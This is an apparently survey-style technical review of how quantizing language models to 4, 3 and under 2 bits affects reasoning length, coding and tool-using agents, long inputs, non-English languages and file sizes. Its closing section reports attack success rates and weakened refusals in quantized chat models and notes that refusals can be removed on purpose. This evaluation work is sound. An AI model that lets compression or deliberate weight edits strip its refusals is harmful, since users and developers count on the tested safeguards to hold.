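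Replacing one of the 4-bit agent's actions with the 16-bit model's changed the outcome of 15.5–20.9% of runs, but the gains and losses were about equal. Using an action from a second 4-bit copy, made with different calibration data, changed about as many outcomes. Single decisions clearly matter in these tasks, but the 16-bit model's decisions were not reliably better. On a separate set of telecom tasks, substituting one action from the 16-bit model made results slightly worse, possibly because the 4-bit agent had trouble continuing from it.

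### Reasoning at 4 and 3 bits

Lian and colleagues found evidence that the damage can nevertheless add up. They tested three reasoning models at 4 and 3 bits with five quantization methods, though not every method on every model. The methods were plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, HQQ, which needs no calibration text, and ParoQuant, which rotates the weights to even out extreme values. The table gives the average score on six reasoning and coding benchmarks for two of the models, and the change in the length of their reasoning.

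| Copy | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B length | Qwen3-30B score | Qwen3-30B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 72.5 | – | 74.8 | – |
| 4-bit plain rounding | 61.2 | +43% | 75.6 | +43% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6 | +12% | 74.6 | +4% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 73.2 | +8% | 74.1 | +14% |
| 4-bit HQQ | 70.7 | +6% | 77.3 | +4% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | +49% | 74.7 | +19% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | +276% | 68.4 | +33% |
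| 3-bit HQQ | 55.4 | +292% | 64.4 | +60% |

At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B scores within about a point of the original model with every method except HQQ, which scores 2.5 points higher, probably by chance. Qwen3-4B's score depends much more on the method, especially at 3 bits.

The 3-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B lost far more accuracy on some benchmarks than on others. Its score fell from 94% to 89% on GSM8K, where the original model writes about 1,100 tokens of reasoning per question, and from 76.7% to 20% on AIME25, where it writes about 21,000. The larger drop on AIME25 is consistent with errors compounding over longer reasoning, but the problems are also much harder. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the copy's score also fell from 92% to 41% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises for which the original writes only about 4,700 tokens.

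Lotfi and colleagues found a similar collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, 3-bit AWQ cut the score from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened the average reasoning from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With 3-bit GPTQ, the score was 71.6% and the reasoning was 32% longer than the original's. The 4-bit copies stayed close to the original, and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family lost only 4% on average with 3-bit AWQ.

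Both studies found the worst damage in small models quantized to 3 bits with particular methods. Neither tested llama.cpp's "3-bit" files, which use more than 3 bits per weight, so using one is probably less risky than these results suggest.

### Right answers that the model abandons

To explain why the reasoning got longer as the answers got worse, Lotfi and colleagues sorted the small model's wrong answers on MATH-500 by cause. They used GPT-5 as a judge after checking that it agreed with people more than 95% of the time. In some cases, which they call overthinking, the model reached the right answer in its working but then doubted it or started again, and never gave it as the final answer.

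| Copy | Wrong answers | Of these, overthinking |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 72 | 19 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 265 | 139 |

Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 extra errors. Even if the model had kept all 139 right answers that it reached and then abandoned, it would have scored only about 75%, so it had also lost some ability to solve the problems.

The researchers then made 50 words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "perhaps", less likely during generation, which requires no further training. Across five models, this shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. Making 50 random tokens less likely had no consistent effect, which supports the idea that needless changes of direction caused some of the errors.

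### How longer reasoning can cancel the speed gain

Lian and colleagues measure the extra reasoning with a token-inflation ratio:

token inflation = (copy's average length − original's average length) ÷ original's average length

Each inflation figure is the average of the percentage increases in reasoning length on the individual benchmarks. An inflation of 276% means that the copy's reasoning is nearly four times as long as the original's. For Qwen3-4B with 3-bit AWQ, most of that average comes from MBPP, where the reasoning grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600. The average inflation on the other five benchmarks was 140%.

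A quantized model produces each token faster but may need more of them, so

copy's time ÷ original's time ≈ (1 + token inflation) ÷ speed-up per token

In tests on a server program, 4-bit weights increased token generation speed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, but producing 20–40% more tokens is enough to cancel that gain. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to complete BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits. 4-bit GPTQ lengthened the model's reasoning on BBH by 28%.

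On a home computer, it is harder for longer reasoning to cancel the speed gained from quantization. Q4_K_M made Llama 3.1 8B 2.5 times as fast on Apple's M2 Ultra, so a copy with that speed-up would have to write more than 2.5 times as much as the original to take longer. The better 4-bit methods lengthened reasoning by only 4–14%, but a poor 3-bit copy could still take longer than the original.

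Accuracy scores alone don't always show this increase in output length. When quantized to 4 bits by plain rounding, Qwen3-30B scored as well as the original but wrote 43% more. Asking for less reasoning is not a reliable fix. An instruction not to restate earlier points shortened the 4-bit Qwen3-4B's reasoning on MBPP by 30% but lowered its score from 90% to 81%.

The calibration text made a much larger difference. With 3-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-4B scored 28% on average and used about 30,000 tokens when calibrated on Wikipedia text. When calibrated on worked mathematics solutions written by the original model, it scored 65% and used about 12,000. Lian and colleagues used the mathematics solutions for their main results, so a publisher who calibrates GPTQ on ordinary text may get worse reasoning than their scores suggest. With quantization-aware training, the model scored 68% and used 9,500 tokens,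 while the original scored 73% and used 8,500.

### Coding agents

A coding agent can test its program instead of relying on its own judgement, which should make small errors easier to fix. Mehboob and colleagues gave competition problems in Python to four agents, one using Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and the others using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each agent could run code and see the output, normally up to five times per problem.

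| Model | 16 bits | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.8% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 13.9% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Devstral Small | 4.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |

None of the eight differences from 16 bits is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the scores are so low that the test has little power to find a loss. The original Devstral solved only 16 of its 345 attempts. Even a copy that gained no successes would have had to lose at least nine of the original's for its loss to be significant after the correction, and nine is more than half of Devstral's total. A serious loss therefore remains possible, and the 32-billion-parameter model did lose 23% of its original score with AWQ.

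The way the model reached its solutions changed more clearly. The original 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 17 attempts without running any code and in 10 after running some. The AWQ copy succeeded in none without running code and in 25 after running some. The copy may have followed instructions more often, because every agent was told to test its code before answering, and an agent that tests a correct program once counts as having run code. These figures therefore don't show that the copy could no longer write a correct program at the first attempt and needed the feedback.

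Devstral's share of attempts with a valid tool call instead fell from 8.7% to 1.2% with GPTQ. Most of its calls had the wrong format even at 16 bits, so the agent was hardly testing its work, and its results are little evidence of whether testing makes up for rounding.

### Agents that use other tools

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, measured errors and recovery separately. They ran several Gemma and Qwen models on τ²-bench at 16, 8 and 4 bits. In its telecom tasks, the agent and the simulated customer have different tools. For example, only the customer can switch airplane mode on or off. The largest effect was in Gemma 4 31B:

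| Telecom tasks, Gemma 4 31B | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed successfully | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools the agent does not have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per run | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Success in runs with at least one failed call | 55% | 55% |
| Runs that ended because of too many errors | 5 of 456 | 46 of 456 |

The 4-bit agent made the same kinds of mistake as the original but made them more often. Nearly all the wrong calls were to the customer's tools, and only 3 of 1,646 used a name the original had never tried. The final score hardly moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per run. When the researchers rescored the same runs, counting any with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap between the two precisions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. A 4-bit agent may therefore work about as well as the original when it can retry freely, but less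 well when its mistakes are serious or irreversible.

This case was unusual, since only two of ten combinations of model and task type showed a significant rise in errors at 4 bits. Qwen3.6-27B almost never called a missing tool at 16 bits and did so just as rarely at 4 bits. Gemma's problem was also easy to fix. When the software listed the available tools after each failed call and asked the agent to correct itself, the 4-bit copy's wrong calls fell to 2.9% and its score rose to 71.3%, higher than the original's score without this help.

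Quantizing a model to 3 bits can impair its tool use even when it doesn't impair ordinary reasoning. With 3-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-30B kept its average on the six reasoning benchmarks, but Lian and colleagues found that its score on a multi-turn tool-calling test fell from 55.9% to 47.3%. At 4 bits it scored 54.1%. Qwen3-4B's score on the same test fell from 52.1% to 50.9% at 4 bits and to 31.4% at 3 bits.

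*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, reports less favourable results for 4-bit models. It tested 15 models on 12 kinds of task and found losses of 1–3% for tool use and for planning a sequence of steps, but 10–15% for realistic applications. Those applications were tested only on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and include simulated science experiments, text adventure games and planning puzzles. The figures are rough because each set had only 20 to 90 test environments. Elsewhere in the study, Qwen2.5-3B lost up to half its score on some planning tasks, while the 32-billion-parameter version lost nothing.

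Newer and larger models did better on ten computer-security tasks. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of Qwen model and precision three times per task in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*. The table shows how many of each combination's 30 runs succeeded, for the models tested at more than one precision.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
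|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21 | 21 | – |

All these differences are small enough to be chance. With 30 runs, the standard error of a 60% score is about nine points, or nearly three runs, so the study could miss a moderate loss. The effect on speed was clearer. On the four hardest tasks, the typical run of Qwen3.5-27B took 2,777 seconds at 16 bits and 1,574 at 4. The 4-bit mixture-of-experts model, however, was slower than its original, which the researchers attribute to the software that ran it. Speed can affect success when there is a time limit. Qwen3.8-27B solved four more of the hardest runs at 8 bits than at 16, at least partly because the slower 16-bit version kept running out of time. The 8-bit version also solved four fewer of the easier runs.

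These studies all used server formats. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) instead tested llama.cpp files on 20 order-processing tasks in which a tool failed once and then worked on a retry. It mainly compared Q8_0 and Q4_K_M copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using five versions of the instructions. On tasks that both copies of Qwen could complete when nothing failed, Q8_0 scored 50 points lower than Q4_K_M with one version and 35 points higher with another.

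The scoring rule could also reverse the result. With one set of instructions, Llama's Q8_0 copy led by 28.3 points if the program accepted an unevaluated expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" as an answer, but trailed by 15 points if the program required the final number and strictly correct formatting. Results for Llama in Q3_K_M also varied with the instructions: it recovered from none of 32 failures with one set and from 22 of 32 with another. There were too few tasks to establish which format is better, but the figures show that a test with a single prompt could support either conclusion.

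### Long inputs

A user may also give a model a long document, in which it must find and use details spread over many thousands of tokens. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In some tasks, the models had to find a piece of information hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text. In others, they had to judge claims about whole novels or write biographies and stories.

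Across all the tasks, the 8-bit methods lost less than one point on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ lost 2.7 and NF4 lost 6.9. (NF4 comes from the bitsandbytes library and needs no calibration text.) The 4-bit losses grew with input length, averaging as much as 23% on the search tasks at 128,000 tokens, depending on the method. The questions about novels are less informative because the 16-bit originals scored only about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

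The good result at 8 bits is reassuring because localbench had found an unusually high KL divergence on long documents even in Q8_0. A model can apparently still find the right information when quantization changes its next-token probabilities. It is less clear how well 4-bit llama.cpp files retain this ability, because the study did not test any llama.cpp formats.

The averages also hide a 59-point loss by Llama 3.1 70B on a multilingual search task with NF4. Qwen2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, gained slightly with the same format, so neither size nor the number of bits can explain the gap. Llama's 70-billion-parameter models have collapsed in other tests too, at 8 bits in the study of Finnish health records and at 4 bits in the test where Kübler and colleagues suspected a bug in vLLM. Mekala and colleagues also ran their models in vLLM, so the software could be part of the cause.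 They saw a noticeable loss in Llama 3.1 70B with the usual 8-bit GPTQ recipe too, and had to change the recipe to restore the model's accuracy.

### Languages other than English

Many quantizers calibrate and test their copies mainly on English text, which could hide damage to other languages. On the multilingual search task, which covered 26 languages, Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit copies lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, depending on the method. With NF4, the loss was 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in those with little text online, such as Swahili and Tamil. At 8 bits, no group of languages lost more than 1.3 points.

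The gap between English and other languages can be much wider at 3 bits. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits with English calibration text multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic. Perplexity rose only slightly more in French and Spanish than in English. A correction trained separately for each language removed 70–83% of the increase for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.

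English calibration text may contribute to uneven losses across languages, but it is not the only cause. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) found uneven losses even with NF4, which uses no calibration text. The tests used ten-option multiple-choice questions in eight languages on small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. The table gives the scores of the larger Gemma model, E4B, and the share of its accuracy that the 4-bit copy keeps after subtracting the 10% expected from guessing.

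| Language | 16 bits | 4 bits | Kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.5 | 61.2 | 92% |
| Hindi | 56.8 | 52.9 | 92% |
| Chinese | 54.4 | 50.3 | 91% |
| Russian | 58.5 | 52.9 | 88% |
| Japanese | 59.0 | 53.2 | 88% |
| Swahili | 49.2 | 42.0 | 82% |
| Arabic | 48.6 | 37.2 | 70% |
| Yoruba | 23.0 | 18.2 | 63% |

Hindi did as well as English, while Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, did worse, so script alone does not predict the loss. The pattern also depends on the model. Qwen3.5-4B kept 94% of its above-chance score in Arabic but 65% in Swahili.

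Several of the Qwen results look more like a problem with the format of the answers than the collapse in the model's grasp of a language that Soualhi describes. Qwen3.5-4B scored 3.6% in Hindi at 16 bits, well below what guessing would give, so it must often have failed to produce any of the ten options. The largest drop in the study, from 23.6% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-2B in Russian, also ends below the level of guessing. Quantization may have made that model worse at Russian, or just worse at replying with a single letter.

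## What survives below 3 bits

People compress models below 3 bits per weight mainly because the largest ones otherwise fit only on servers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion weights, needs about 160 GB at 4.5 bits but about 82 GB at 2.3 bits, which fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* offers a model with a trillion weights in 240 GB instead of 600 GB.

Quantizing below 3 bits doesn't shrink the very largest models enough to fit on well-equipped machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 TB at full precision. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes a "1-bit" file of 594 GB, which needs 610 GB of memory. AtomicChat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* warns that even its smallest file, at about 540 GB, is too big for well-equipped machines, which top out at 512 GB. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* demonstrates the model running on four Nvidia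 B200 server cards.

### How a "1-bit" file is built

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token goes to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, and the experts hold about 2.72 trillion of the 2.8 trillion weights. Publishers can therefore compress the experts heavily and keep everything else at higher precision without making the file much larger. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* uses these formats:

| Part of the model | Format | Bits per weight |
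|---|---|---|
| Experts | IQ1_S | 1.56 |
| Attention | IQ4_XS | 4.25 |
| Shared experts, which process every token | Q5_K | 5.5 |
| Token embedding table and output tensor | Q6_K | 6.56 |
| Router, which chooses the experts | 32-bit | 32 |

llama.cpp's built-in rules also raised some expert tensors in ten layers to Q2_K. The whole file averages about 1.66 bits per weight.

Unsloth found that storing one kind of attention tensor in DeepSeek V3.1 at 8 bits instead of 4 greatly improved accuracy while adding only about 100 MB, less than 0.1% of the file.

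As at higher precisions, the label understates the average. The figures below are calculated from the sizes of Unsloth's files.

| Model | Label | Size | Actual bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1-bit | 594 GB | 1.70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.84 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8-bit | 240 GB | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1-bit | 206 GB | 2.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2-bit | 255 GB | 3.04 |

IQ1_S is about the lowest precision to which llama.cpp can quantize the experts of an ordinary model. To get K3 under 512 GiB, qtum removed 64 of the 896 experts in each layer, choosing those that contributed least on the calibration text. In one layer, the most used expert processed 57,948 tokens and the least used processed only 52. The resulting file is 503 GiB. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 1.92 to 1.96, within the margin of error, but such a test could easily miss damage to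 subjects that the calibration text hardly covered.

### Why the last bits matter most

Information theory limits how accurately any method can store weights. If the weights are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the smallest possible average squared error at *R* bits per weight is

σ² × 2^(−2R)

The error is at least 0.4% of the variance at 4 bits, 1.6% at 3 bits, 6.3% at 2 bits and 11.5% at the 1.56 bits of IQ1_S.

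Practical methods do worse than this. Sukthanker and colleagues compressed weights from Llama 3.1 8B to 2 bits, after transforming them to be nearly normally distributed. Plain rounding with one scale per 128 weights gave an error equal to 25% of the weights' variance. Choosing the best four values reduced it to 11.8%, and a codebook for groups of eight weights reduced it to 8.0%. This helps explain why llama.cpp's smallest formats use codebooks.

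### What 78.9% agreement means

Unsloth reports that its 6.2 GB file of Qwen3.8-27B is 89% smaller than the original and has about 72% top-1 agreement with it. It gives these figures for K3, whose "1-bit" file is 62% smaller than the full-precision version:

| File | Bits per weight | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 1.70 | 0.565 | 78.9% |
| UD-IQ1_M | 1.85 | 0.479 | 81.2% |
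| UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.03 | 0.378 | 84.1% |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.46 | 0.178 | 90.4% |

Many tokens, such as the end of a long word, are so easy to predict that even a badly damaged model gets them right. An agreement of 78.9% therefore does not mean that the copy keeps 78.9% of K3's capability.

The remaining disagreements also compound over longer outputs. For a small Qwen3.8-27B file with 77% top-1 agreement, Unsloth reports 8% on Divergence-300, its test of 32-token outputs. The larger 9.83 GB UD-Q2_K_XL file scores around 25%. Unsloth warns against using the 1-bit files for agents because they get stuck in loops, return empty answers and fail to call tools. It recommends them only for very short factual questions.

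One wrong token can also ruin a long piece of work. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* graded programs for a simple game on ten features. Two programs generated with the 131 GB file scored 7 and 7.25 out of 10, but neither ran. One contained the meaningless line `score =!inc`.

Newer 1-bit copies of other models seem to do better. In November 2026, Unsloth reported that a 1-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. A model would need to call tools to get such scores, so the warning about Qwen3.8-27B doesn't apply to every 1-bit copy. Measuring how much capability the DeepSeek copy lost would require the original model's scores under the same conditions.

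### DeepSeek V3.1 on the Aider test

The best-known evidence on how low-bit files perform comes from Aider Polyglot, a test of writing and editing code in several programming languages. Unsloth published results for DeepSeek V3.1 in September 2025. David Sluys, a regular contributor to the Aider community, ran most of the tests, with about three runs per file. The scores count problems solved within two attempts.

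| Version | Size | Bits per weight | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 671 GB | 8.0 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| "5-bit" | 484 GB | 5.8 | 70.7% | – |
| "4-bit" | 387 GB | 4.6 | 69.7% | – |
| "3-bit" | 300 GB | 3.6 | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| "2-bit" | 255 GB | 3.0 | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| "1-bit" | 206 GB | 2.5 | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| TQ1_0 | 170 GB | 2.0 | 50.7% | – |

With reasoning, the 3-bit file scored only half a point below the original, a difference too small to mean much. But that file averages 3.6 bits, and even the "2-bit" file averages slightly more than 3. The files that average less than 3 bits lose far more. The "1-bit" file keeps 76–78% of the original's score, and the smallest file keeps 71%.

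Unsloth writes that other publishers' 1-bit and 2-bit files failed to load or produced nonsense. But its own table includes a 239 GB file from another publisher that scored 64.0%, almost the same as Unsloth's 235 GB file at 64.3%. Unsloth replaced the chat template in some of the rival files for the test because it was faulty.

### Tests by other people

qtum measured Unsloth's 594 GB file of K3 on Wikipedia text and found a perplexity of 1.88, compared with 1.35 for the full-precision version. qtum's own file, which is 2.4% smaller, had a perplexity of 1.92. qtum competes with Unsloth, so a result that slightly favours Unsloth's file is fairly credible. Unsloth had reported a larger rise, from 1.46 to 2.58, probably on different text.

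Neither result is strong evidence of K3's ability to solve problems. The test by qtum used only 12 passages of 512 tokens, and the original model's perplexity of 1.35 is so low that K3 probably saw these articles in training. The test also favours qtum's own file, because qtum calibrated it partly on passages from the same Wikipedia collection.

Two files of similar size can differ enormously. According to Unsloth, another publisher's 619 GB file of K3 had a perplexity of 54.6. The model matters too, as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF* illustrates:

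| Format | Bits per weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Q3_K_M | 3.88 | 1.62 |
| IQ3_XXS | 3.15 | 1.67 |
| Q2_K | 2.99 | 1.76 |
| IQ1_M | 1.89 | 3.70 |
| IQ1_S | 1.72 | 4.11 |

Perplexity hardly changes down to 3 bits, then more than doubles by 1.9. K3's perplexity rose by only 40% at a similar size.

Scores on knowledge benchmarks decline more steadily. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tests Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, with a method that gives some experts more bits than others. The last column shows scores minus the 25% expected from guessing.

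| Average bits in the experts | Average of eight tests | MMLU | MMLU kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7 | 67.9 | 100% |
| 2.75 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 85% |
| 2.5 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 78% |
| 2.0 | 62.6 | 50.3 | 59% |
| 1.75 | 59.0 | 44.8 | 46% |

Models compressed below 3 bits lose more accuracy on harder tasks, so testing only school arithmetic can miss large losses. *ProQuant* (2026) compares methods for compressing Qwen's mixture-of-experts models. When two existing methods compressed one model to 2.5 bits, it scored 94% and 95% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, close to the original's 96%. But its score on the competition problems of MATH-500 fell from 95% to 52% and 40%, and its score on a tool-calling test fell from 63% to 30% with both methods.

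Sukthanker and colleagues found the same split between choosing answers and producing them. They used YAQA, a codebook method that takes about 2.3 bits per weight. "Questions" is the average of seven question-answering tests, and "Generation" is the average of GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

| Model | Questions, 16 bits | Questions, 2 bits | Generation, 16 bits | Generation, 2 bits |
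|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 71.0 | 63.3 | 73.2 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.6 | 66.0 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

The two 2-bit scores in each row of the table come from different files, because a different calibration text worked best for each kind of task. The Phi copy that did best on questions scored only 12.2 on generation.

With its chat template, the original Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 92.7% on HumanEval, while a 2-bit copy scored 75.0%. On GSM8K, the scores were 91.1% and 58.0%. Without the template, the 2-bit copy seems to lose nothing on generation, because the original itself scored poorly on HumanEval.

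### The "2-bit" model that took 7 bits

Sukthanker and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 40 of the harder MATH-500 problems. It solved 67.5% at 16 bits, 65% at 4 bits and 50% at "2 bits", but the researchers warn that the "2-bit" model actually took 7.23 bits per weight.

The extra bits came from the codebooks. The method, VPTQ, stores a 16-bit code for every eight weights, or 2 bits per weight. But each codebook has 65,536 patterns of eight numbers, and this version stored a separate one for every tensor in every expert. Those tensors are small, with 768 × 2,048 weights each, so at 16 bits per number the codebook adds

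(65,536 × 8 × 16) ÷ (768 × 2,048) ≈ 5.3 bits per weight

The "2-bit" model was therefore larger than a Q6_K file would be. When the experts in a layer shared codebooks, the average fell to 2.09 bits. Sukthanker and colleagues tested that version on all 262 of the harder problems:

| Precision | Accuracy | Answers cut off at 8,192 tokens | Accuracy with a repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.1% | 27% | 77.1% |
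| 4 bits | 67.6% | 32% | 72.1% |
| 2.09 bits | 40.5% | 54% | 63.4% |

The loss on the larger test is much greater, and with 262 problems, that loss is too big to be chance. Much of it came from the model repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. A repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less likely, raised the 2-bit model's score by 23 points. The penalty also helped the original model, which still led by almost 14 points.

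### Models trained for very few bits

Prism ML's ternary Bonsai 27B takes up about 7.2 GB, slightly more than Unsloth's smallest copy of Qwen3.8-27B. Prism ML prepared its model's weights to take only three values, while Unsloth rounded Qwen's weights, which were not prepared for so few values, to the nearest ones available.

llama.cpp's Q1_0 format stores only the sign of each weight and one scale for every 128 weights. It suits models trained to work with such weights. When qtum used it on K3's experts, the file shrank to 467 GiB, but the perplexity rose to about 500,000 and the model was useless.

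Training is not always better than careful compression afterwards, however. Sukthanker and colleagues compared three approaches at about 2.1 to 2.3 bits on the seven question-answering tests, where guessing scores about 29%:

| Model | Rounding each weight separately | Training with rounded weights (EfficientQAT) | Codebook without training (YAQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 29.3 | 57.3 | 63.3 |
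| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.4 | 69.0 | 66.0 |

Training improved a format that otherwise left the models scoring no better than chance, but the codebook did better on two of the three models without any training. Training the codebook can help further. A short run that adjusted only the codebook raised one Phi copy from 44.9% to 57.7% on GSM8K.

These training runs were fairly brief, so they are weak evidence of how good a model like Bonsai can be. The fairest comparison for Bonsai would be a codebook copy of its source model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the same file size.

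### A huge model at 2 bits or a smaller one at 4

Above 3 bits, a larger model at lower precision usually beats a smaller one at higher precision. The Aider results suggest that this stops being true somewhere between 2 and 3 bits. Qwen3-235B-A22B, about a third the size of DeepSeek V3.1, scored 59.6% without reasoning, presumably at full precision. A Q4_K_M copy would take about 144 GB and probably score nearly as well, since large models usually lose little at 4 bits. DeepSeek scored only 50.7% in 170 GB and 55.7% in 206 GB.

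At 225 GB, or 2.7 bits, DeepSeek scored 61.2% and overtook Qwen's score. At 255 GB it led by 6 points, although Qwen's model would fit in that much memory at 8 bits. Of these two models, the larger is the better choice only with well over 200 GB of memory. They come from different developers, so the size at which the larger model overtakes the smaller may be different for other pairs.

Smaller models give a similar picture. Phi-4-mini takes 7.7 GB at 16 bits, while Sukthanker and colleagues put a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B at 9.2 GB. With chat templates, they scored as follows:

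| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, 16 bits | 81.4 | 73.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2 bits | 58.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 |

The larger Qwen copy uses more memory than Phi, but it is only slightly ahead on two tests and is far behind on arithmetic. Phi would also lose little at 8 bits, where it would need less than half as much memory as the Qwen copy.

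Owners of very large machines face the same choice with Moonshot's models. The 594 GB copy of K3 needs about as much memory as the 584 GB GGUF file of the older Kimi K2.6, which is close to the 4-bit precision of Moonshot's release. K3 is the stronger model as released, but at 1.7 bits per weight this copy is well below the point where DeepSeek V3.1 lost its advantage on Aider.

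## Whether refusals and removed knowledge survive quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and test those refusals before release, but many people run copies that the developers never tested. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) notes that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable, and assume it still refuses harmful requests.

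Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals on purpose, so quantization gives little help to someone determined to misuse the model. Accidental changes from quantization matter more to people who expect the copy to behave like the model the developer tested.

### Refusal rates before and after

Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat with sampling settings that weaken refusals, and this rate was 25.1% for the 16-bit model and 42.4% for a copy quantized to 4 bits with AWQ. The paper reports a rise from 0.3% to 42.4%, but the 0.3% comes from a standard test. Across six settings, the 4-bit copy's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points higher than the original's. For Gemma 7B, the increase was 5.7 to 7.5 points.

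The 8-bit copies did almost as badly, which is surprising because later studies find little change at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that fine-tune the model. They got attack success rates of up to 85% when the training data contained harmful examples, but those results reflect the fine-tuning more than the rounding.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) included llama.cpp's formats in its tests of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. For each format, the table gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, in either direction.

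| Format | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 points |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 16.4 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 points |

The Q4_K_M result is reassuring because the format is so popular. The GPTQ and AWQ results are harder to interpret. With GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B refused 68 points less often on the study's other measure of refusals, but its text quality score rose by 8 points. A 4-bit copy should not write much better than its original, so the software or the prompt format may also have differed.

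A quantized model's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is a poor guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% on medical exam questions, while its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%.

### Telling a change in refusals from general damage

A badly damaged copy can get a misleading safety score. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Gemma 7B produced nonsense after 8-bit quantization with SmoothQuant, yet two automatic tests gave it an attack success rate of 100%. A test for usable harmful information would presumably have given the same copy a perfect safety score.

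Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, avoided this problem by having five linguists sort the answers to 1,067 risky questions, with a separate category for gibberish and repetition. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Gibberish or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
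| 16 bits | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 bits (QUIK) | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
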